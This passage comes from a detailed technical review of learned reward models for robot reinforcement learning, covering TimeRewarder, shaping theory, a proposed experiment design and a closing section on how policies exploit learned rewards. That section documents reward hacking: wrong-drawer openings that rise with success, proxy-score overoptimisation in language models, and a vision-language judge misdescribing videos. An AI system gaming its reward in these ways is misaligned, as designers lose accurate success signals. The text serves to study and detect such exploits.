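TimeRewarder therefore replaced only the part of the hand-written reward that scores each step. The robots still relied on the simulator's success test, which is also hand-written and reads the exact positions of objects. Results hardly depended on α, except that the robots never succeeded when it was set to zero.

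The experiment does not show that the success signal is indispensable. The 200,000 training steps amount to 400 attempts, at the 500 steps per episode that Luo, Zhang and colleagues give for Meta-World. The robots were still improving, and longer training might have produced complete successes. They might also have settled just short of the goal, because without the bonus the last tenth of the task adds only 0.1 to the reward. Training until progress levelled off would show which is the case.

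Liu and colleagues also tested TimeRewarder on pushing a cube in ManiSkill and report strong performance. They say that they trained the robots "based purely on these rewards", but also that the set-up was identical to the Meta-World experiments, which included the bonus. Even if they left the bonus out, the task is a weak test, because it is one of the two ManiSkill tasks that robots in the *Reward Design Agent* experiments learned from the success signal alone.

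*MVR* reports a similar failure that a short training budget cannot explain. Luo, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated humanoids for ten million steps, with three runs per task, on standing, running, crossing slopes and sitting on a movable chair. Returns stayed below 8 out of a possible 1,000 with the learned reward alone, compared with 512 to 648 with the hand-written reward alone and 735 to 919 with both. This learned reward measures how well a video matches a short caption such as "a humanoid robot walking", so it may be a poorer guide than a model trained to estimate progress.

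### The results side by side

The table includes four earlier results in which a learned judgement took the place of the true success signal.

| Study | Reward | True success signal kept? | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Learned plus success | Yes | DrQ-v2, 200,000 steps, 8 runs | Beat the hand-written reward on 9 of 10 tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned alone | No | DrQ-v2, 200,000 steps, 8 runs | No successes |
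| Alakuijala and colleagues | Learned plus success | Yes | SAC, up to 800,000 steps, 5 runs | 78%, against 58% for success alone and at least 98% for hand-written |
| Luo, Zhang and colleagues | Learned plus success | Yes | TQC, 1 million steps, 5 runs | 51%, against 44% for hand-written |
| Luo, Zhang and colleagues | Learned plus hand-written | No, hand-written reward instead | TQC, 1 million steps, 5 runs | 54%, against 44% for hand-written |
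| Luo, Zhang and colleagues | Learned alone | No | TQC, 10 million steps, 3 runs | Returns below 8, against 512 to 648 for hand-written |
| Zhou and colleagues | Learned plus success | Yes, according to the formula | SAC, 1 million steps, 5 runs | Matched or beat hand-written on at least 4 of 8 tasks |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Learned plus hand-written | No, hand-written reward instead | DreamerV3 | Return of 814, against 154 for hand-written, on one task |
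| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Learned plus success | Yes | DrQ-v2, limited steps | 85%, against 25% for success alone, on reaching |
| *Robometer* | Learned progress and learned success | No | Several kinds of policy learning | 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best baseline |
| Tan and colleagues | Learned progress and learned success | No | Real robots | 85.0% on average over three tasks |
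| *CriticHack* | Robometer's success score | No | 5,040 episodes from a pretrained policy | Up 10.2 points from 17.2% |
| *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* | Vision-language model's judgement of success | No | Pretrained policy inside a world model | Up from 43.4% to 49.4% |

### Learning without a true signal

The last four rows show that robots can improve without a true success signal. In each case, a model's judgement that the task was complete replaced that signal. TimeRewarder's robots, by contrast, had no reward for finishing once Liu and colleagues removed the bonus.

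Tan and colleagues report the highest success rate of the four. Their reward model needs more preparation than a general-purpose one because, according to *Robometer*, it requires an image of the goal and fine-tuning on one example of each task.

The improvement multiple for *Robometer* covers online reinforcement learning, learning from recorded data and selecting demonstrations to imitate. It compares Robometer with the best competing method in each category, which is not necessarily training on the success signal. A multiple also doesn't show the starting success rate, since raising success from 10% to 24% and from 40% to 96% are both 2.4-fold improvements.

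The drawer policy in *CriticHack* and the policy trained in a world model both succeeded fairly often before reinforcement learning began. An imperfect judge can help such a policy if it favours successes over failures often enough. The judge still has to be good, since a weaker one reduced success to 31.7% in the world-model experiment. In the drawer task, the policy also opened the wrong drawer more often as its success rate rose.

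Unlike these policies, TimeRewarder's robots had no pretrained skill and no reward for finishing. Either difference could account for their failure. Training the same robots with a learned success detector in place of the simulator's test would show whether a reward for finishing is enough or whether they also need a better starting policy.

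## Explaining a gain over the hand-written reward

TimeRewarder beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine of ten tasks. If each task were a coin toss, a method would win nine or more about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. TimeRewarder may have won because its learned reward is a better guide, because it had expert videos that the baseline lacked, or because the baseline was easy to beat. The explanation matters because a designer who can get the same gain by adding a bonus to an existing formula has no reason to train a reward model.

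### The best possible shaping

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the potential, but some potentials speed up learning much more than others. Ng, Harada and Russell singled out the *optimal value* V*(s), the return that the best policy would collect from state s. In a task without randomness, the shaped reward for taking action a is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

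Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. The *optimal advantage* A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) minus the highest Q* value available in state s, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one.

Suppose a robot needs three more steps to open a drawer, each step gives a reward of −1 until the drawer is open, and there is no discounting. V* is then −3.

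| Action | Steps remaining afterwards | Original reward | Return if the robot then acts perfectly | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Wait | 3 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Move back | 4 | −1 | −5 | −2 |

The original reward is the same for all three actions, so the robot has to learn what happens several steps later before it can tell them apart. If the reward is the advantage instead, the best action gives the highest immediate reward.

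Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, prove that this always works. The highest reward in every state is 0, so no plan can earn more than 0, and taking the best action every time earns exactly 0. Every state therefore has an optimal value of 0 under the new reward, and the value of an action is just its immediate reward:

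Q′(s, a) = A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a)

The discount factor no longer matters. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting task as having a planning horizon of 1, and notes that the resources reinforcement learning needs can otherwise grow exponentially with the horizon.

Liu and colleagues justify TimeRewarder with a similar argument. When each step is penalised, the optimal value depends only on how many steps remain, which an expert video records. For a video of T frames, perfect predictions would give 1/(T − 1) for a step forward, 0 for waiting and −1/(T − 1) for a step back. Multiplying these by T − 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, each 1 more than the corresponding advantage in the table. A perfect TimeRewarder would therefore rank the actions correctly without lookahead, provided the expert took the shortest route.

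A hand-written reward can also rank actions correctly wherever its score rises along the best route. Better shaping therefore explains the gain only if Meta-World's hand-written rewards have flat or misleading stretches that TimeRewarder's scores lack. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two rewards for such stretches.

Such differences can be large. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid world and kept the 5,000 whose best policy was the one they wanted. They then trained an agent with each reward for 10,000 steps using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores a value for each action in each state. The number of correct actions varied widely from reward to reward.

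Sowerby and colleagues also measured how far ahead an agent must look under each reward, by finding the smallest discount factor that still gives the right policy. Agents usually learned faster with rewards that needed less lookahead. But when the researchers constructed rewards for a range of lookaheads, agents learned fastest at an intermediate value.

### Rewards learned from preferences

A reward model can approximate the optimal advantage without anyone intending it to. Designers often train reward models on people's choices between two short clips, using a model g that assigns a number to each step:

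P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σg₂ − Σg₁))

Here Σg₁ and Σg₂ are the sums of g over the two clips. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more reward, which makes g the reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best decisions, a quantity they call regret.

In the drawer example, a clip of two steps forward and a clip of two steps back each have a total reward of −2, so someone who judged by reward would choose each half the time. The forward clip has a regret of 0 and the backward clip has a regret of 4, so someone who judged by regret would choose the forward clip 98% of the time. If people judge by regret, the g that best fits their choices is the optimal advantage, even if the designer calls it a reward.

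Knox and colleagues compared three rewards for Q-learning in 100 random grid worlds. Q-learning was fastest with the exact optimal advantage as the reward, slower with an approximation of it learned from 100,000 preferences in each world, and slowest with the true reward.

The test favours the learned reward in two ways. Knox and colleagues tuned the Q-learning settings on ten of the learned functions, not on the true reward. They also generated the preferences from regret with a program, so the data matched their theory exactly. The result doesn't apply directly to TimeRewarder, which uses no preferences, or to Robometer, which trains on comparisons but takes its dense reward from a separate progress output. It does support the general explanation that a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one.

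### Errors in the approximation

Preferences between clips of equal length cannot determine the absolute level of the learned reward, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount. The best action may therefore have a reward above or below 0.

Adding 1.5 to the advantages in the drawer example gives rewards of 1.5 for moving forward, 0.5 for waiting and −0.5 for moving back. Opening the drawer at once earns 4.5 and ends the episode. Waiting for ten steps earns 5, and the robot can still open the drawer afterwards, so without a time limit it gets the most reward by never finishing. TimeRewarder's scale corresponds to adding 1, which gives waiting a reward of exactly 0, so a small positive error is enough to reward waiting. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant does no harm, but errors that differ between states can still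 do harm.

Knox and colleagues found that they could predict the damage from the total reward of the best loop, meaning the most rewarding route back to the same state. If that total is positive, training favours policies that never finish the episode, and if it is negative, training favours ending the episode even when the task calls for continuing. They compared training on the learned function with choosing its highest-valued action in each state. The two methods gave different returns in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75.

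Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 at every further step, moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not completely remove the bias.

Sapora and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a learned reward will be well shaped. They found that modern methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour, often produce rewards that train policies far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the expert was recorded. Shaping the reward with a strong policy's value estimates as the potential sped up learning, but searching directly for a potential that made training fast worked significantly better. Their explanation is that these estimates are accurate only in states the strong policy visits, while shaping matters most early in training, when a weak policy visits different states.

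TimeRewarder has the same problem because all its videos show successes. Liu and colleagues reduced it by recording the expert from a much wider range of starting positions than Meta-World's default. The model therefore learns from more varied scenes, but none of them show the expert making a mistake.

### Fewer states to explore

Good shaping can also keep a robot from exploring irrelevant places. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies at one end. Without guidance, the agent has to search both halves, but with a rough estimate of each state's value it can ignore the half that leads away from the goal.

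Their theory assumes an estimate Ṽ that may be too low, but by no more than a known factor β:

V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s)

Suppose Ṽ is 0.2 in some state and β is 2. The true optimal value there is at most 0.4, so an agent that already knows of a route worth 0.6 does not need to explore that state further. If β is 4, the limit rises to 0.8 and the agent cannot rule the state out. A more accurate estimate therefore leaves fewer states to search.

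Gupta and colleagues build this limit into an existing algorithm that adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. They cap each estimated value at β × Ṽ and shrink the bonus in proportion to Ṽ, so the agent spends less time on unpromising states. They prove that the total return lost while learning has two main parts. One grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The other grows with the square root of that number, but depends only on the states the estimate could not rule out.

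The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states and a known reward function. TimeRewarder's robots used DrQ-v2, which explores by adding random noise to its actions and has no such bonuses or caps. The theory therefore explains how shaping can help but not how much it helped in that experiment. A hand-written reward can also rule out states, so TimeRewarder would gain an advantage this way only if it ruled out more. Recording where the gripper went during training under each reward would show whether TimeRewarder's robots wasted less time.

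### Guidance before contact

Liu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that Meta-World's hand-written formulas often give limited feedback before the robot touches the object, while TimeRewarder rewards small advances from the start. The approach to the object takes up some of the frames in a video, so TimeRewarder learns to treat it as progress.

The way Meta-World's designers wrote their reward formulas only partly supports this. According to McLean and colleagues, the older set started from one formula for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. That formula described the approach in detail, guiding the gripper above the object and then down before closing the fingers. The designers adapted it to other tasks by removing the steps those tasks did not need.

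The newer formulas score several conditions between 0 and 1, such as whether two positions match, and multiply the result by 10. To combine conditions that must hold together, the designers used the Hamacher product:

ab / (a + b − ab)

A low score for holding the object can reduce the reward for approaching it. Suppose a is the score for being near the object and b is the score for holding it. If the gripper moves closer and a doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward rises from 0.71 to only 0.87 when b = 0.1, but from 1.96 to 3.83 when b = 0.9.

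The designers combined other conditions with a weighted sum, in which an approach term keeps its full weight. The hand-written reward should therefore give weak feedback before contact on some tasks and adequate feedback on others. If the explanation is right, TimeRewarder's lead should be larger on the tasks where that feedback is weak.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether guidance before contact explains TimeRewarder's lead. Their ablations changed how the model learned but not when the robot received the reward. A direct test would start every episode with the gripper already at the object. If guidance before contact is the cause, most of the lead should disappear. One could also withhold the learned reward until the first contact and check whether the robot still learns faster than with the hand-written reward.

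### Information from the expert videos

TimeRewarder's 100 videos for each task show how to complete it from start to finish, including where to grip and in what order to move. The robots trained on the hand-written reward never received this information. The 200,000 training steps also don't include the expert's attempts.

The amount and type of video matter. With a single Meta-World video, robots trained with TimeRewarder rarely succeeded on the three tasks Liu and colleagues tested, and adding 20 videos of people helped substantially. With 100 Meta-World videos, adding the human videos made learning only slightly faster. Most of the gain Alakuijala and colleagues reported also depended on videos from the simulator.

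However, the videos cannot fully explain the gain, because the six other learned rewards that TimeRewarder beat on nine tasks used the same 100 videos. How a method turns the videos into a reward therefore also makes a large difference.

TimeRewarder also draws on hand-written knowledge, in the form of a working solution to each task instead of a reward formula. Liu and colleagues recorded the videos by running Meta-World's scripted policies, programs that people wrote for each task. On a new task without such a script, someone would have to provide the demonstrations another way.

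For reference, Liu and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the expert's actions. But they did not give the expert's attempts to the robots trained by reinforcement learning on the success signal or the hand-written reward. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the learned reward and how much from having an expert.

### A baseline tuned for something else

A hand-written reward can be poorly designed even when its formula has access to the simulator's exact state. Researchers commonly treat it as an upper limit because of that access, but McLean and colleagues report that, for some tasks, optimising Meta-World's older reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. Outperforming that reward on one of those tasks would be only weak evidence that a learned reward is good.

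The newer formulas are better, partly because their designers kept adding conditions until training worked. They aimed for a high success rate with PPO within 20 million steps, and reached about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Liu and colleagues used a different algorithm, camera images instead of exact positions, and 1% as many steps. They call their baseline Meta-World's ground-truth dense reward but don't say which version they used.

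The reward version affects some algorithms more than others. McLean and colleagues used each version to train single policies to perform a set of ten tasks. The newer rewards produced the large gain for PaCo and also raised success from 61.4% to 83.2% for MOORE and from 71.4% to 84.9% for Soft Modularization. The version made no statistically significant difference for MAML, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks.

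In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this dependence directly in a grid world. The agent must eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true measure of performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

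In one study, Q-learning agents were trained on 5,196 reward functions, and the functions were ranked by how well the agents did on the true measure. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07. The rankings under two different learning rates had a τ of 0.11. On a set of 107 reward functions, the correlations between the rankings from pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

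One reward function gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Agents trained on it with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, were not hungry on about 23% of their million training steps. With another algorithm, A2C, the figure was 0.01%. A researcher who tested only A2C would have concluded that the reward was useless.

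Experienced designers make the same mistake. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. Sixteen of the 30 also submitted a reward that the wrong policy maximised in at least one layout.

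All this evidence comes from one small grid world. It shows that a reward can suit one algorithm and fail with another, but it doesn't show that Meta-World's rewards do. The newer formulas can work outside PPO, since Alakuijala and colleagues' SAC policies reached 98% success on 25 tasks with a hand-written reward. Liu and colleagues used only one algorithm, DrQ-v2, so it may also be that TimeRewarder suits that algorithm unusually well.

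Reward code written by language models is further evidence that hand-written rewards can be improved. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka with similar methods, which give the model the task description and often the simulator's source code. It reports that the resulting rewards typically far surpass those written by people. These methods need no expert videos, so a reward can beat a hand-written formula without demonstrations or a learned image model.

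A benchmark's own reward is one of many formulas its designers could have written, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one round of Eureka on Meta-World's button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight rewards. After a million steps of PPO, the best gave 89% success and the worst 0%.

However, these methods have an advantage because they train many policies and keep the best reward. Eureka chooses it using the benchmark's own score. A high score can also be misleading. On two tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, simple hand-written scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned rewards comparable to those of the best trained policies.

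### The bonus, the scale, the budget and the tasks

The gain could also have causes unrelated to how well the learned reward tracks progress. For example, the robots trained on the hand-written reward may not have received the success bonus.

A missing bonus could matter even with Meta-World's newer formulas, because their extra reward for finishing may be small. Suppose a formula gives 9 per step when a drawer is almost open and 10 when it is open. Finishing increases the reward by only 11%. If the largest reward in the first 100 episodes was 3, Liu and colleagues' rule would add a bonus of 30, so each successful step would be worth 40 and the robot would have a much stronger incentive to finish.

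An extra success bonus cannot explain the 10-point gain in *MVR*, where Luo, Zhang and colleagues added the learned reward to the hand-written one.

The size of the rewards matters as well. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are best, but it changes the values the critic has to predict. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward at every step adds up to 100 times its size, so a success bonus of 0.3 adds up to 30, a reward of 10 to 1,000, and a reward of 1,200, typical of success under the older formulas, to 120,000.

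McLean and colleagues found that the critic's prediction error was much lower with the newer rewards than with the older ones. The two sets also differ in design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. However, the designers of the newer rewards found that multiplying them by 10 seemed to help PPO. Liu and colleagues adjusted the success bonus to the scale of each learned reward, but describe no similar adjustment for the hand-written one.

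The short training budget could explain TimeRewarder's higher success rate at 200,000 steps, but not its faster learning.

The choice of tasks could also matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* names four Meta-World tasks on which its methods still had room to improve: picking and placing, pushing, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. Only opening a drawer is among Liu and colleagues' ten tasks. Their selection is not obviously easy, since it includes difficult tasks such as pushing a kettle with a stick. But few of the ten require the repeated back-and-forth movements that Liu and colleagues identify as TimeRewarder's main weakness, and a set with more such tasks might reduce its lead.

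### An experiment to separate the explanations

Eight training conditions would separate most of these explanations:

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | The baseline |
| Hand-written reward, rescaled | Whether the size of the rewards held the baseline back |
| Hand-written reward plus success bonus | Whether the bonus accounts for the gain |
| Hand-written reward, rescaled, plus success bonus | Whether the two changes work together |
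| Success signal alone | Whether the robot needs a dense reward |
| Success signal plus demonstrations | Whether expert information is enough |
| Success signal plus learned reward | The full method |
| Learned reward alone | Whether the success signal is necessary |

Every condition should use the same tasks and observations and receive the same tuning effort. Otherwise, the settings may favour one reward, as in Knox and colleagues' Q-learning test. With ten tasks and eight runs of each, the experiment needs 640 training runs.

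Training should continue until success levels off, as judged by a rule fixed in advance, such as no improvement over the last 500,000 steps. Researchers should report both the final success rate and the number of steps needed to reach a chosen rate, such as 80%, because the reward that leads to faster learning can differ from the one that leads to the higher final rate.

In the demonstration condition, the expert's attempts would go into the replay buffer. DrQ-v2 cannot learn from stored steps without actions, so these attempts would include the expert's actions, which TimeRewarder's videos do not. The demonstration condition would therefore have more information than the learned reward had, and if it still does worse than the learned reward, the learned reward must be contributing something beyond access to an expert. If it does as well or better, the actions may be the reason.

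| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A bonus or rescaling brings the hand-written reward level with the full method | The original baseline was at a disadvantage, and a designer who has a formula doesn't need a reward model |
| The success signal alone matches the full method | The learned reward adds nothing, and the hand-written reward was holding the robot back |
| Demonstrations match the full method | Expert information could explain the gain, and a designer who has recorded actions can use them directly |
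| The full method learns faster, but all the dense rewards reach the same final success rate | The learned reward saves robot time but does not produce better policies |
| The full method still leads after every condition has levelled off | The hand-written reward leads to worse policies or leaves the robot stuck |
| The learned reward alone eventually matches the full method | The short budget caused the earlier failure, and the success signal is unnecessary on these tasks |
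| The learned reward alone levels off just short of the goal | The robot needs a separate reward for finishing |

If the full method still learns faster or reaches higher final success, a few more runs could narrow down the cause. Starting episodes with the gripper at the object would test the explanation based on contact. Repeating the comparison with SAC and PPO, and with both versions of Meta-World's rewards, would show whether the baseline suits only certain algorithms. If the lead remains after all these changes, better shaping becomes the most plausible explanation, and researchers could check it by measuring how often each reward gives its highest immediate value to the action the expert would take.

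## How policies exploit learned rewards

A learned reward can raise a robot's success rate while also teaching it unwanted behaviour. Exploits that lower the success rate are easy to notice, but those that leave it unchanged or occur while it rises show up only in other measurements or on video.

### Success and wrong-drawer openings rise together

In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues started from a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by removing the noise in several steps. It had learned from demonstrations, never from a learned reward, before they fine-tuned it with PPO. Five runs used Robometer's success score as the only reward, and five control runs used the simulator's graded completion reward.

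They tested the starting policy and the ten final policies on the same 512 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of each episode, and classified the outcomes from the simulator's state. They counted an episode as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. They repeated the procedure with the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model and with Robometer's published training recipe, with three runs of each.

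The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

With Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 14.1% to 25.0% and became almost as common as successes. The success rate also rose, from 17.2% to 27.4%, and the mean score rose from 0.32 to 0.46, so learning looked healthy by both measures. The usual warning sign, a falling success rate, never appeared. With true completion as the reward, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures hardly changed.

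Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in wrong-object failures. These rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, while the change in the five completion runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. If the reward made no difference, the probability of two groups of five separating completely would be 0.8% (2 of the 252 possible groupings). Luo and colleagues then ran three more of each, and the two groups still did not overlap.

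Luo and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved during training with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the action probabilities of two policies. Both groups ended at nearly the same distance from the starting policy, so the Robometer policies had not simply changed more. The gap between the two rewards also remained at every threshold from 5 to 50 mm, so the result does not depend on the 20 mm threshold.

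Some of the successes had the same fault. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of those extra successes the robot also opened the upper drawer. Successes in which the robot opened only the middle drawer rose by 4.8 points with Robometer and 10.8 with completion.

Most of the starting policy's failures achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with higher-scoring episodes, regardless of which drawer the robot opened. Across five Robometer runs from a second starting policy, 302 episodes that had ended in some other failure became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Both outcomes had already increased by the first check, a quarter of the way through training, and kept increasing. Stopping early would therefore have meant fewer wrong-object failures but also fewer successes.

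### The same failure with other rewards and on a real robot

Training with either RoboReward-8B or Robometer's published recipe increased wrong-object failures about twice as much as success. Robometer's recipe penalises the robot for each step until Robometer's success detector ends the episode. In episodes from the experiments with a frozen policy, the detector fired at step 236 of 300 on average when the robot opened the wrong drawer, and at step 295 when it opened the right one. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore bring a smaller total penalty, and the recipe gave a wrong-drawer failure a higher return than a success in about seven of every eight pairs.

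Luo and colleagues then ran the starting policy, three Robometer policies and three completion policies on a real Franka arm, without further training. The physical cabinet matched the simulated one in size and position. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

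After Robometer training, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it opened the right one. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each completion policy. The gap is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap uncertain. The success rates under the two rewards were too close to tell apart.

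An earlier hardware test used only one policy per reward and 40 trials per policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but with so few trials the difference could have been due to chance. A short test on a real robot can easily miss an increase of this size.

### When the score rises and success falls

The better-known pattern is over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies. They could check the gold score at any point, as a robotics researcher can check success in a simulator.

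As a language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks where its derivative, α − β log d − β, is zero:

log d = α/β − 1

The gold score returns to zero where log d = α/β. At that point, d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. On this curve, a model whose gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 10 would lose the whole gain by the time the divergence reached about 74.

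Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which makes the curve partly predictable. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at a similar distance from the starting model. Penalising this distance raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

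Watching for this curve would not have revealed the wrong-drawer problem, because success was still higher at the end of training than at the start. But Luo and colleagues did see success fall in their frozen-policy experiments, where they trained only a selector that chose the noise sequence. The table shows the five drawer runs with Robometer, before and after training. The last column gives the number of successes when they trained the same selector on true completion.

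| Run | Test episodes | Mean score | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures | Successes with completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 32 | 0.41 → 0.71 | 4 → 3 | 9 → 24 | 24 |
| PPO 2 | 32 | 0.39 → 0.81 | 11 → 2 | 4 → 28 | 19 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 0.34 → 0.77 | 6 → 2 | 6 → 28 | 18 |
| GRPO 1 | 64 | 0.30 → 0.79 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 | 54 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 | 58 |

The last column shows that the frozen policy could do the task, but the selector, using Robometer's score, chose noise sequences that opened the wrong drawer. The fall in success is statistically clear in three of the five runs, and the rise in wrong-drawer failures is clear in all five. These five runs were the worst cases. Across all the frozen-policy experiments, which also included the stacking task and LIV, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings.

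Counting only wrong-object failures can also make a policy look better when it has become worse. In one drawer run with LIV, the score rose while successes fell by 7 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures fell by 10. The robot more often opened neither drawer far enough to count.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same divergence in models that take images and text, and calls it a "scissor curve" because one line rises as the other falls. It also compares answers from before and after reinforcement learning, and finds that those whose proxy reward increased were more likely than answers overall to fail an independent check. Training had therefore selectively strengthened errors, so the episodes whose scores have risen most are a good place to look for them.

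Success can also stay at zero while the reward climbs. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement of success. The reward increased during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. A designer watching for a drop in true success would have missed the problem, because success never rose above zero.

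### Failures that score as successes

Many of these exploits depend on *false positives*, which are failures that the reward model scores as successes. Gumbsch and colleagues measured how often these occurred in a can-moving task, using demonstrations cut off at every possible point. The vision-language model labelled every finished clip a success, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. It often did so when the robot had only picked up the can.

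When successes are rare, even a moderate error rate can lead the model to reward more failures than successes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 episodes and the model wrongly accepts 26.1% of the other 90. It then rewards 10 successes and about 23 failures, so 70% of the rewards go to failures. Gumbsch and colleagues measured the 26.1% rate on parts of successful attempts, so the rate for a learning robot could be higher or lower.

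Older reward models can reward familiar motions that make no progress. The two that rewarded the mid-air motion in Liu and colleagues' failed window attempt were VIP, which compares the current image with a goal image, and Rank2Reward, which learns the order of video frames. PROGRESSOR's reward also spiked early in that attempt. In a failed basketball attempt, the robot gripped the ball but never lifted it. PROGRESSOR's reward levelled off after the grasp, leaving little incentive to lift the ball.

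Newer and larger models make similar mistakes. Lee and colleagues give three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, scoring real robots from 1 to 5:

- A robot missed a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave it 5.
- A robot pulled the drawer open. The model gave it 2.
- A robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel at the end. The model gave it 5.

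The researchers then asked the model to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly but reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box, neither of which the video clearly showed. Its description of the successful attempt ended before the drawer opened. The model seems to have filled in or left out the decisive moment.

Lee and colleagues also trained real robots on these scores, and on scores from RoboReward-8B and from people. They tested each policy in 20 trials per task.

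| Source of the reward | Putting the monkey on the towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini's scores barely helped on the monkey task, where counting a toy held in mid-air as a success would remove the robot's incentive to put it down. But three selected examples cannot show how often each error occurred. Missed successes may also have slowed learning, because they reduce the reward for the right behaviour, even though a robot cannot exploit them.

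False positives do further harm when the reward model also decides when an episode ends. In *Robometer*, Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the highest score when a real robot picked up the wrong object. The episode then ended early and the error earned a full reward. Training raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, where the reward model also decided when to begin the second stage, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward and reached 70% with Robometer. Robometer did not do as well on the drawer cabinet, where it made the same kind of error.

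A reward model can also miss when an attempt goes wrong. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, but RoboReward's progress score stayed high. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in progress scores generally. A robot that overshoots its target or moves without effect can still produce an image in which the task looks nearly complete.

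### What to monitor

The designer needs a record of the starting policy's behaviour, because some failures exist before training and others appear during it. Repeating the same test at regular intervals shows which ones are growing. The test should be independent of the reward model. Five measurements cover the exploits described so far:

- **Success rate.** A fall is a clear warning, but a rise does not rule out an exploit.
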